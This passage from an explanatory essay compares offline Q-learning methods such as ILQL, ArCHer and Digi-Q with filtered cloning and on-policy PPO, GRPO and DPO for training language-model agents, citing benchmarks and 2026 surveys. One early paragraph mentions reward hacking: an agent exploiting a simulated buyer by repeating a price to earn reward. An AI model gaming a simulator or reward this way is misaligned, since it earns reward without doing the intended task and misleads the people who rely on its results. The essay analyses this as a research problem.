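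These problems need different remedies. A conservatism penalty, a token filter or weaker steering can limit exploitation, but none of them adds information to a critic that cannot distinguish good questions from bad ones, and a heavier penalty may remove some of what the critic has learned. Comparing predicted values with actual returns, as Kumar and colleagues did for simulated robots, would help identify which problem is present in dialogue.

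Exploiting a simulator is a different problem, because the critic may correctly predict that repeating a price earns reward from the simulated buyer. A more accurate critic would then make the agent exploit the simulator more effectively.

### Later designs did beat filtered cloning

In Q-learning's defense, the method that beats it is rarely filtered cloning. In the 2023 benchmark, ILQL outscored filtered cloning in nine of ten rows. Filtering even hurt performance in chess, where a model trained only on won games made illegal moves 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for plain cloning. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that the filtered model learned from winning positions but kept ending up in other ones.

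Later designs, including offline ArCHer in Twenty Questions and Digi-Q on phone tasks, also beat filtered cloning. Digi-Q did better with TD learning than with Monte Carlo returns, but its large model was frozen and its screens recurred, which avoided two of the suspected causes of trouble.

The April 2026 hierarchical agent with progress summaries scored higher, but its results are weaker evidence for Q-learning. With Llama 3, it scored 77.8 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 68.3 for GLIDER, and succeeded on 97.8 percent of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.4 percent. Removing the offline reinforcement learning stage lowered its ScienceWorld scores, but cloning on the summarized data alone already beat the earlier methods. The reported ablations also did not test filtered cloning or a one-step critic trained on the same mixture of good and bad attempts.

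The reply is therefore convincing against filtered cloning and less so against one-step methods.

### What agent training uses in 2026

Offline Q-learning plays a small part in current training. In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy, meaning a model learns from text it has just generated and then discards that text. PPO and GRPO dominate. The survey's section on value-based methods covers six, including ILQL, while its table of GRPO variants lists 21. These counts reflect published research and don't measure what share of companies' training runs use each method.

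Work on multi-turn agents follows the same pattern. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares PPO, GRPO and two other policy-gradient methods. *PEARL* (October 2026) presents GRPO and PPO as the standard choices before proposing its own addition. PPO still uses some TD learning, since its critic learns partly from its own predictions, but the critic trains on fresh attempts that can expose its mistakes.

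ILQL beat PPO in six of the 2023 benchmark's ten rows, so that benchmark does not explain this preference. Yang and colleagues point instead to sampling and memory requirements. A model can generate many answers to the same mathematics problem and compare their scores, whereas a PPO-style critic is often a second model of the same size. Rewards that a program can check also made on-policy training attractive. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, credit such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. In one of their comparisons, reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics competition from 39 to 71 percent.

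Repeated sampling also avoids the problem of unique histories. At the midpoint of the guessing game, a program could restart from the same conversation 20 times, ask about water in half the attempts and ask an uninformative question in the other half. Comparing the average results would show which question is better, without a critic. *PEARL* compares branches with different outcomes in a similar way. Such restarts are possible in a simulator but not with a customer.

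Offline training remains common in other forms. Yang and colleagues give direct preference optimization (DPO) as the most prominent example. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a Q-function. They also cite a comparison in which online and partly online training consistently beat offline DPO, though this is weak evidence about offline Q-learning over several turns.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that developers now routinely follow offline learning with planning, learning from context or online fine-tuning. They argue that this changes what the offline stage should aim for. A conservative method may give an unfamiliar action almost no probability, so the agent may never try it, even when new experience could show that it works.
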